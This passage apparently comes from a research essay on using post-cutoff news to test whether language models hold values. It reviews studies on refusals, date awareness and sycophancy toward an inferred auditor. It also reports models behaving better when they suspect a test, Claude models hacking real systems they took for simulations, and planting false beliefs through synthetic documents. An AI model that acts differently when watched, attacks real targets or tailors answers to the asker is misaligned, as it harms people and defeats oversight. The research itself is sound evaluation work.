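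Wired attributed the errors to the models' training cutoffs, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the chatbot had earlier failed to search when it should have. Searching is slow and expensive, so each company's software uses undisclosed rules to select which questions need it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore used less computing power on it.

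The Tow Center's explanation is plausible, but it is based on repeating one question once. Marcus also got better answers than Barrett a couple of hours later, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched the problem. A patch would explain the correct answer on 5 January just as well as chance variation in when ChatGPT searches.

Testers can remove this variation by switching search off, but denials that the event happened may then become more common. A model that answers "The United States has not invaded Venezuela" has given no opinion on whether the raid was justified, but a careless grader could count the answer as a defence of the United States.

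Denials do the most damage when they affect one side more than the other. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Poli-Bias* with invented violations of international law set in 2028. They gave seven models two versions of each scenario that differed only in which country was the aggressor. For example, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill Ukrainian civilians in one version, and Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians in the other. Another model scored the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 15.

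In 22% of pairs about countries in conflict or political tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of one version but not the other. A larger Qwen model did so in 14% of pairs, and the other five models in less than 3%. When Abboud and colleagues left out every pair with a rejected premise, Qwen3.5-122B's average inconsistency fell from 4.96 to 3.27. This removed about a third of its apparent bias, but the omitted pairs may have been the most contentious ones and might have scored high even without the rejections.

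Rejecting only one version can be reasonable, because information about a real war makes the reversed version less plausible. When Abboud and colleagues moved the scenarios to 2023, a year the training data cover, Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose to 28%. Testing with real news raises a similar problem, because events that make headlines are often ones a model would have rated unlikely.

### Refusals and caution

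Models also decline to judge recent claims more often than older ones. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models whether claims were true or false and let them answer "Unknown". GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to 7.5% of claims from before 2024 and 29% of those from 2025. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more recent model, were 5.6% and 9%. The study used the same dates for every model instead of each model's own cutoff, so the newer claims were not equally new to all of them.

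GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 71% of the newer claims, but its score on them was no better than guessing. Whether a model answers is therefore a poor sign of whether it has any information about the event.

Refusals do more harm when they depend on the subject than when they are random, because they bias the sample as well as shrink it. For example, a model may decline to discuss a new abortion law but readily discuss a new speed limit. The remaining answers then over-represent uncontroversial subjects, on which most people and most models agree.

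Caution is harder to spot because the model still answers. It may list arguments for and against the fireworks ban and conclude that reasonable people differ, even though it would have taken a side on an older ban. A measure that averages support, opposition and neutrality, like that of Bhatia and colleagues, would then understate how strongly the model holds the value.

### A model's sense of the date

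A model is more likely to treat a report of an event as mistaken or hypothetical if the model places the event in the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the current one. The researchers asked models for the current year, and they also checked which verb tense models predicted after a given year. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2050 there", "will". For the tense test, they looked for the first year in which present and future forms together were more likely than past forms.

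In 13 models without post-training, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by an average of 2.7 years. The models' direct answers became reliable only with post-training. Before post-training, a small version of Olmo 2 gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After supervised fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the year its training data ended.

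By default, models tend to treat the end of their training data as the present. For Claude Fable 5.1, a vote in November 2026 would be five months in the future. The usual remedy is to state today's date in the system prompt, but this may change only what the model says when asked the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models 351 different years, from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small Olmo model that they had fine-tuned with such a prompt named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The problem persisted in larger models. Qwen3.5-9B always named the stated year, but its tenses matched only 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B also always named the year, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time, the best result of any model.

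These results probably overstate the difficulty for testers, who need to shift a model's assumed date by months rather than centuries. The verb a model chooses after "In 2026 there" is also a narrow measure, since a model could choose the wrong one and still accept a news report. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" does not show that the model will treat a recent event as past.

### Suspicion of being tested

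A detailed account of an event that is missing from a model's training data may look to the model like a scenario that a tester made up. Recent models often suspect tests even without such a cue. In trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

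It is less clear how this suspicion affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

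One small experiment suggests that models may behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task on which they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, at 57% and 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the same happens with moral questions, a model will seem more principled on new events simply because they look more like tests.

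Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

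In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident at AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

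Hacking exercises differ greatly from questions about referendums, and in Anthropic's four cases the models were explicitly but falsely told that nothing was real. Still, the AISI result is a warning for anyone studying values, because a model may agree that an event is real and then respond as if it were not. We can't predict how this would distort its judgments. A model that treats the Maduro raid as fiction may excuse it more readily, or it may apply a strict principle because nothing seems to be at stake.

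### Who seems to be asking

A questionnaire can also suggest what sort of person wrote it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models adapt their political answers to that person. They gave six models three standard sets of questions, the largest drawn from Pew Research Center surveys that record how Democrats and Republicans answered. They then repeated the two smaller sets and the 500 Pew questions on which the parties differed most, adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

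For every Pew question, the researchers checked whether each model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Model expected the person to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
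| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence moved every model's answers 28 to 62 percentage points closer to the Republicans'. On the study's main measure, this shift was about eight times as large as the shift in the other direction, partly because models that already sided with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions had little room to move further left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe a person without giving any information about them, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They conclude that political audits partly measure how models accommodate an imagined auditor assumed to want left-leaning answers.

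The study clearly shows that answers depend on the stated asker. Its case that an imagined auditor causes much of the usual left lean is less convincing. If it did, describing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American should have removed a good part of that lean. Those descriptions moved the answers to the right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative sentence.

The conservative sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could read it as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel, who would expect a committed model to resist, argue against this reading because the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right. But if the models were all answering like a conservative, they would end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would move furthest.

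A multiple-choice question about a new vote, with a neutral fact sheet attached, looks much like an audit. If the tester asks about older votes more casually, the model may infer a different kind of asker and answer differently for that reason alone. The tester should use one format throughout and vary the asker deliberately. If a model supports a fireworks ban when a dog owner asks and opposes it when a fireworks seller asks, its answer is weak evidence that it holds any particular value.

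### Ways of telling a model about an event

A tester can tell the model about an event in a plain statement, show it a news article or search results, or train it further on text about the event. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared prompting with further training by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, ranging from believable news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

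For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For further training, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the weights directly, which worked poorly.

The model applied most claims in related tasks, whether it got them from a prompt or from further training. For example, the researchers gave it a false baking temperature and then asked it to write code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against a claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the further-trained model mostly kept to it unless the claim was absurd. The prompted model's internal representations of the claims also differed from those of facts it had learned in ordinary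 training.

When a model is asked a single question about a new event, a clear statement in the prompt may therefore be enough for it to accept that the event happened. In a long conversation, or when it has to defend its view, the model may start to doubt that the event happened, and a change in its judgment may then reflect that doubt.

However, the study provides limited evidence about how models react to recent news. Its claims about events after Llama's cutoff were false denials that surprising real events had happened, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. A model with no news from that period already finds it plausible that Assad is still in power, but has to be convinced that he fell. Before further training, Llama also declined to answer half of the open questions about these events because they came after its cutoff. Training reduced this to 20%, and the reported scores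 cover only the questions it answered.

Slocum and colleagues did not test articles or search results. An article can make an event more believable by giving a source, names and places, but it may also favour one side. Search results appear to reduce refusals, but a model can pick up opinions from them as well as facts. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search for the claims it had failed to judge correctly, its overall share of "Unknown" answers fell from 17% to 3%.

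Further training gives the most durable acceptance, but it partly defeats the purpose of using a new event. A model trained on 40,000 documents about the fireworks ban could draw on them, including any opinions they contain. For most tests, a dated statement with a named source and a few concrete details is a better choice.

### Checking that the model accepts the event

Before asking for a judgment, the tester should check whether the model accepts that the event happened, preferably in a separate conversation that uses the same description, because the check might make the model suspect a test. A direct question is not enough, since Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers. The tester can also ask about a consequence of the event, as Slocum and colleagues did. For example, a shopkeeper in Basel might ask how many noisy rockets to order for the next few summers. A model that accepts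 the result of the vote should mention the coming ban without a reminder.

If the model fails the check, the tester can add detail to the description or tell the model to assume that the stated facts are accurate. Such an instruction lowered the inconsistency scores of three of the seven models that Abboud and colleagues tested. Their instruction also called the scenario hypothetical, which a tester using real news should avoid because the model may then treat the event as fiction. The model will still fail the check on some events. The tester should report the results with and without those events, because they are probably the more surprising ones.

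Testing the model on older events in the same format helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of novelty. The tester could write the same kind of fact sheet for the March 2026 vote on taxing married couples, which Fable 5.1's training data probably cover. If the model is just as guarded about that vote as about the fireworks ban, the fact sheet or the multiple-choice format is a more likely cause than the event's novelty.

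Invented events show how a model reacts to something it cannot have read about. Abboud and colleagues included imaginary countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, alongside real countries without recent conflicts. The models were inconsistent about both groups, with average inconsistency scores between 2.2 and 3.8, so only inconsistency above that level could be due to the countries in conflict. Made-up names reveal that the countries are fictional, so an invented referendum in a real Swiss canton would be a closer match for recent news.

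Testers can also use invented events to evaluate the acceptance check. If a model accepts an imaginary referendum as readily as a real one, passing the check shows only that the model goes along with whatever the prompt states. That may be enough for the tester's purpose, provided the model goes along with old, new and invented events alike.

Suppose the model takes no side on 10% of the old votes, 30% of the new ones and 30% of the invented ones. Its extra caution about the new votes probably comes from not having heard of them, because it is equally cautious about votes that never took place. If it took no side on only 10% of the invented votes, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation, and the tester should check whether the new votes concern more divisive subjects.

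## Telling a learned value from a recalled opinion

Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 accepts that the Swiss voted to ban noisy fireworks and answers that they were right. The answer may reflect a general concern for animals, or it may repeat an opinion about fireworks that was in its training data years before the vote. Psychology questionnaires, which researchers often use to measure models' values, pose a simpler form of the same problem because many of their questions and scoring rules have long been on the web.

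### Questionnaires that models already know

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four widely used questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and dark traits such as narcissism. They hid the key word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the models to fill it in. The models supplied the right word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. The models did worse when asked to produce whole items from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their text was on average no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait.

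The models were much more accurate about the scoring. When asked which trait each item measures, they scored 0.94 out of 1 on average, while guessing among five traits would score 0.2. Han and colleagues also told the models to choose answers that would produce a particular score. On a five-point scale, random answers would miss the target by about 1.7 points on average. GPT-5 missed by 0.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 0.5.

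Not all of this requires memorization. Someone who has never seen the questionnaire can tell that a reserved person scores low on extraversion. Han and colleagues did not include a questionnaire published after the models' cutoffs, which would have shown how much a model can work out without having read the items. The last task also shows only that models can produce a chosen score on request. Still, a model that recognizes a question as a measure of fairness can answer as a fair person would, whether it remembers the question or only understands it.

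A model's answers to questionnaires may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary tasks. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in such tasks. They looked for sexist language in reference letters, differences in the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users, and moral priorities in advice on everyday dilemmas. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some of the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that models with less prejudiced scores tended to behave in more prejudiced ways.

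Jung and colleagues also reworded the items, partly to control for contamination, and the models' answers stayed fairly consistent. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, but a model can recognize what a question measures in any wording.

### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it and can still reach the right verdicts. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, discussed the distinction between moral performance and moral competence with his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means basing them on the considerations that matter morally.

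*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we often explain people's good performance by their competence. A model trained on much of the web could also perform well from memory. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments, and a model that had memorized those judgments would do well on such a check.

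Researchers describe the facsimile problem in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts reasoning about a moral problem with reproducing patterns from the training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead describes a model that imitates the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. A model that only reproduces patterns could still have a stable commitment that it picked up from its training text. Testers can check for stability by comparing answers across many cases, but they cannot easily tell from answers alone whether the model reasoned.

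May recommends testing models on questions they have not seen. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of the roadmap's examples, in which a father donates sperm to help his son conceive a child. The case looks like incest but has different ethical implications, so a model that relies on the resemblance would probably condemn it for the wrong reason. The example is now less useful because the roadmap came out by April 2026, and a model with a June cutoff may have been trained on the case and the researchers' comments on it.

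### Why a new event does not settle the matter

Events after the cutoff supply ready-made new questions, but the debate behind a new event is often old, as it was for the fireworks ban. Suppose a Swiss canton votes in 2027 on banning robot lawnmowers at night because they injure hedgehogs. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff may well include complaints about lawnmowers injuring hedgehogs, and if so, the model can repeat an opinion from that data.

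A model that has read nothing about an issue can still copy its stance from a similar one. If its training text contained many arguments against banning leaf blowers, it may oppose a proposed lawnmower ban because both concern garden machines. It can also copy a party's known position. A fact sheet that names the Green Party as the proposal's sponsor makes this easy, and leaving out the name may not help, because a proposal's content often reveals which parties would support it.

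In each case, the model gives a definite opinion on an event absent from its training data, and that opinion may be fully consistent with concern for animals.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A tester needs to work out what each possible source of a stance would lead the model to do in other cases. The model may recall a position it has stored on the issue itself, or follow the nearest precedent by copying its position on the most similar issue it knows. It may also be playing a role, such as the even-tempered assistant that post-training taught it to be, or guessing what the person asking wants to hear. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* links such guessing, known as sycophancy, to training that encourages models to match users' beliefs. Or the model may have a general value that leads it to weigh the same consideration in the same direction on every issue.

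| Explanation | Stance on a new issue | After a change in one morally relevant fact | After a change in who seems to be asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled stance | No consistent pattern, unless the debate is old | Little change | Little change |
| Nearest precedent | Same as on the most similar old issue | Little change, unless a different old issue becomes the closest match | Little change |
| Role or guess about the asker | Whatever suits the role or the asker | Depends on the role | Large change if the model is guessing, little if the role is fixed |
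| General value | Depends on the considerations at stake | Change in the direction the value implies | Little change |

A stable average stance doesn't show whether a model has learned a value, is recalling an opinion or is playing a fixed role. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, a public survey of attitudes around the world. They report that models' answers vary between runs but stay around a stable core, which they call the model's values. A recalled opinion or a fixed role would also produce a stable core.

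Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, which counts against the models simply copying the opinions of one country's public. But post-training could have taught them a role that matches no country's population, so this result does not favour a general value over a role.

Several explanations can be true of the same model. It might recall a stance on abortion, copy a precedent on lawnmowers and weigh fairness consistently in tax questions. So the tester asks which explanation best predicts the model's answers on a given kind of issue.

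### Predicting the model's stances

The test begins with old issues, such as the 48 Swiss votes that Barmettler used. The tester asks the model for its stance on each one, in the format planned for the new issues. People who have not seen the answers then rate how far each proposal serves or harms a few considerations, such as animal welfare, personal freedom and public cost. From the stances and ratings, the tester estimates how much weight the model gives each consideration. A common formula for this is

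log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the model supports a proposal, and each x is a rating from −2 for serious harm to +2 for a large benefit. Each b is the weight of one consideration, except b₀, which measures any general tendency to answer yes. With only 48 votes, the tester should use no more than four or five considerations, because a formula with many weights can fit the old answers closely but predict new ones badly.

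Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, show that a formula of this kind can predict a model's choices. They wrote problems that each offered two options differing in four graded attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. They fitted the formula's weights to a model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 others. Across four families of models and three subjects, the predictions were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, it was the main reason under the formula for less than 2% of the choices.

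The models are unlikely to have memorized answers to these invented problems, so the result is good evidence that they weigh attributes consistently. But the test was easier than the one needed here, because the prompts named each attribute and graded it as low, medium or high, so the models did not have to identify the relevant attributes themselves. The trade-off between safety and efficacy is also familiar, and the models may have learned the usual way to settle it.

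Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute had mattered most. Only 61% of the answers matched the formula's result. That result is an estimate, so errors in it may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a tester should estimate the weights from a model's choices rather than from its description of its values.

### The nearest-precedent baseline

The tester needs to compare the value predictor with a second predictor. For each new proposal, the second predictor finds the most similar old one and predicts that the model will take the same stance again. Software can measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, or people can choose the closest match.

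The tester should make this rival predictor as accurate as possible, because almost any value predictor looks good next to a poor one. The tester can try copying the majority stance from the three or five closest proposals, or the line of the party that usually sponsors such measures. The baseline is whichever version best predicts old stances that the tester has set aside. The old collection should also include issues from outside Swiss politics, since the closest precedent for a lawnmower ban may be a German debate.

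The tester can also check whether an adopted role explains the tested model's stances, for example by asking a different model how a typical AI assistant would vote on each new proposal. If those answers predict the stances as well as the weights do, the results give no reason to prefer a general value over a role as the explanation.

The tester then records every prediction before asking the tested model about the new proposals, so that nobody can adjust a weight or choose a different precedent afterwards. Finally, the tester checks that the model accepts that each event happened, and asks for its stance several times, varying the wording and who appears to be asking.

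### Only disagreements carry information

Suppose the tester has 60 new proposals. The value predictor and the nearest-precedent predictor agree on 40 of them, and the model takes the predicted stance on 36 of those. The predictors disagree on the other 20, and the value predictor is right on 14 of those.

The value predictor has then been right on 50 of the 60 proposals, or 83%. This is weaker evidence of a value than it seems, because copying precedents would have been right on 42, or 70%. The 40 proposals on which the predictors agree cannot help distinguish between them, however accurate both were.

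That leaves the value predictor ahead by 14 to 6. If the two predictors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 0.12), so the result could easily be luck. With 40 disagreements and the same success rate, the value predictor would win by 28 to 12, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.02).

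A small test will also miss many real differences. Even if the value predictor's true win rate on disagreements is 70%, a test with 20 disagreements would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about 42% of the time. A test with 40 would reach it about 70% of the time.

If the predictors disagree about a third of the time, finding 40 disagreements takes about 120 proposals. Switzerland holds roughly ten national votes a year, so collecting that many would take about twelve years. A tester can finish sooner by adding cantonal votes and bills before parliament, and by asking the model only about proposals on which the predictors disagree. Selecting proposals this way is fair as long as the tester does it before seeing any of the model's answers.

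In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to test values against each other. They count a scenario as a conflict only if the two values call for different actions. If telling a friend the truth is both honest and kind, the scenario cannot show which value a model puts first.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the disagreements are independent and that the model takes a side each time. If 15 of the 20 disagreements are about animals, a strong weight on animal welfare could decide most of them, and the tester would have learned about only one of the model's values. If the model declines to take a side, the case counts for neither predictor, and the tester should report how often this happened.

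### Changing one fact at a time

Editing a proposal gives more direct evidence. The tester changes one morally relevant fact in the lawnmower proposal, for instance by saying that sensors reliably stop the machines before they touch an animal. In another version, the tester changes something that should not matter, such as the month of the vote.

Suppose the model supports the original ban in 80% of its answers, the version with sensors in 45% and the version with a different month in 76%. The relevant change moves its support by 35 points and the irrelevant one by 4. We would expect this from a model that gives weight to animal welfare. If the irrelevant change moved support by 30 points, the model would simply be sensitive to small changes in the text.

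*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed irrelevant passages before moral questions. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, such passages can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with a fairly clear answer. A tester who changed only a morally relevant detail could mistake this instability for a moral response.

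Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the proposal, so each change should be checked against it. The instructions for generating irrelevant changes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) allow changes to the weather, the time of day or a minor hobby, but forbid changes to relationships, intentions or outcomes, and limit alterations to about 10% of the text. Changing the time of day would still be a poor choice for the lawnmower ban, because hedgehogs are active at night.

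Relevant changes need a different check, because they can also change which precedent the case most resembles. If the hedgehogs are no longer in danger, the proposal may look more like a dispute about noise, and a model that copies precedents would switch to its stance on noise disputes. The tester should also run the nearest-precedent predictor on the edited version and keep only the edits that leave the predictor's output unchanged.

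Edits can also separate a value from a party line. The same parties may take the same sides in most disputes about animal protection, so a model could take the same positions whether it favors animals or those parties. A proposal to cull an introduced predator that is wiping out a rare bird could divide parties that usually agree. If the model's stance follows the number of animals each version would save, even when the parties it usually agrees with take the other side, a party line is a poor explanation.

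### Invented events

A tester can invent proposals instead of waiting for suitable news, writing as many as the test requires and designing them so that the predictors disagree. Collecting forty disagreements would then take days instead of years.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models on published and newly written moral scenarios. Six models first analyzed 12 scenarios from earlier papers, and 590 people judged their analyses against those of people without training in philosophy. Every model matched or beat the human group on all five measures, which included identifying the morally relevant facts and weighing them. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

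Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that memorization of the published scenarios could explain the difference. But the new scenarios were also harder, because the model had to pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant details. Testing the new scenarios without those details would have separated the two possible causes.

Zhu and Lazar think that sceptics have been too quick to conclude that models reason badly about morality. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared the answers with philosophers' lists for the same dilemmas. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It therefore seems easy to learn from text which considerations people raise, and knowing them is weak evidence of how a model weighs them.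 The gap was wider in free-form answers, where the smaller models covered only 54% to 58% of the points and the leading ones covered 68% to 72%.

To test values, an invented proposal should require a choice between considerations, because mentioning the right ones is not enough. A model may treat invented proposals as a test, and whoever writes them, whether a person or another model, tends to draw on familiar disputes. Real events are less prone to these two weaknesses because nobody designs them as tests. If the value predictor beats its rival on both invented proposals and real events, neither weakness is likely to explain the result.

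### What takes the place of truth

A tester can score a prediction about a model's stance, even though the stance itself has no outcome to score against. If the tester gives an 80% probability that the model will support the lawnmower ban, they can treat the model's answer as the outcome and calculate a Brier score as usual. The score measures how well the tester understands the model, not whether the model's stance is correct.

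To measure how much a model copies, a tester needs a different reference point, such as a newspaper's voting recommendations. A clean control model can then help separate copying from other causes of a change in agreement, much as it can separate leakage from other changes in forecasting scores. Suppose the tested model agrees with the newspaper on 85% of proposals from before its cutoff and 68% of later ones. A control model whose cutoff came before all the proposals agrees on 70% of the earlier ones and 66% of the later ones. The tested model's agreement fell by 17 points and the control's by 4, so about 13 points of the tested model's drop may come from its having read the earlier recommendations or the arguments behind them.

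The assumption that both models would have changed equally without recall is less safe for stances than for forecasts, because good forecasters try to predict the same outcome, but two models may have different values. If the earlier proposals were mostly about animals and the later ones about taxes, and only the tested model shares the newspaper's concern for animals, its agreement with the newspaper would fall even without recall. The tester should therefore match the subjects of the earlier and later proposals, and preferably use a control model from the same developer with similar post-training.

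The control also misses opinions that appear in both models' training data, because the subtraction removes their shared recall. Looking for a sudden change at the cutoff misses them too, because an old debate does not start or stop at that date.

### Is a recalled opinion also a disposition?

Some philosophers would question the contrast between a learned value and a recalled opinion. Freedman and Toni describe a view, which they attribute to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that a belief consists of stable patterns in behaviour, whatever the system is made of. A model that memorized an editorial in favour of banning fireworks could show such patterns. It might support the ban however the question is worded, draft letters in favour of it and recommend it to users who ask. The model would then clearly have a disposition to support the ban. It would have acquired that disposition by reading,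 but people acquire many of their convictions from parents and teachers, and we don't call those convictions fake.

A stance can be a disposition wherever it came from, as the objection says, but some dispositions apply more broadly than others. A model that gives weight to animal suffering will also weigh the harm from lawnmowers that injure hedgehogs and glass buildings that kill birds, and it will support the fireworks ban less if somebody invents fireworks that animals can't hear. If a model has only memorized the editorial, its disposition concerns fireworks, and we have no reason to expect it to respond in these other ways.

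On this view, the difference between holding a value and recalling an opinion is one of degree. It would not matter in practice if a model had memorized a suitable answer to every case that would ever arise. New events matter because no collection of old opinions covers all of them.

Testers also have to measure how far a learned value extends, because its name is a poor guide. A model trained to be "caring", for example, may not care about animals such as hedgehogs. Liu and colleagues trained four open models on single values from the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's intended character, then tested how each training run changed the models' adherence to 66 such values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when they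 applied the two values predicted this moderately well (0.45).

A disposition can shape many of a model's choices without affecting other kinds of behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and promised that if a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

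Three other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, they preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preferences had no detectable effect on quality. The models that wrote the texts could vary the quality of their work, since a plea to make a strong effort produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2%.

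The missing effect does not show that the preferences were only recalled opinions. Developers may have trained the models to translate equally well whichever charity benefits, as we would want. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals. A tester should therefore state which kinds of behaviour a measured value extended to, and not assume that it extends to others.

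### When reading creates a disposition

A developer can also give a model a broad disposition through its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added artificial news articles, research papers, stories and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's added documents, AI systems facing difficult choices behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

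Tice and colleagues then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources about AI safety. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

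| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others, as we would expect if the model had learned only particular cases. The documents about well-behaved AI changed the answers to both sets of questions by similar amounts. The model could not have memorized matching answers to the textbook questions, so the documents had given it a disposition that extended to new cases.

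It is less clear what kind of disposition this is. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety, and the two sets cover related risks, so many of the textbook questions may closely resemble cases in the documents. The model may also have learned a role. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure how a model expects an "AI assistant" to behave, and a model that has read thousands of stories about well-behaved assistants may continue the pattern.

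The effect survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The drop from 40% to 6% is probably too large to be due to chance.

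Changing one fact in the scenarios could help show whether a model has learned a role or a value. Suppose a question asks whether an AI should accept a shutdown order from its developer, and an edited version changes the source of the order to a thief who wants to disable a hospital's alarm system. A model that has learned only that good AI systems accept shutdown would comply in both cases, but one that gives weight to legitimate human control or to the patients' safety should treat the two orders differently.

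## Experiments with recent votes and moral dilemmas

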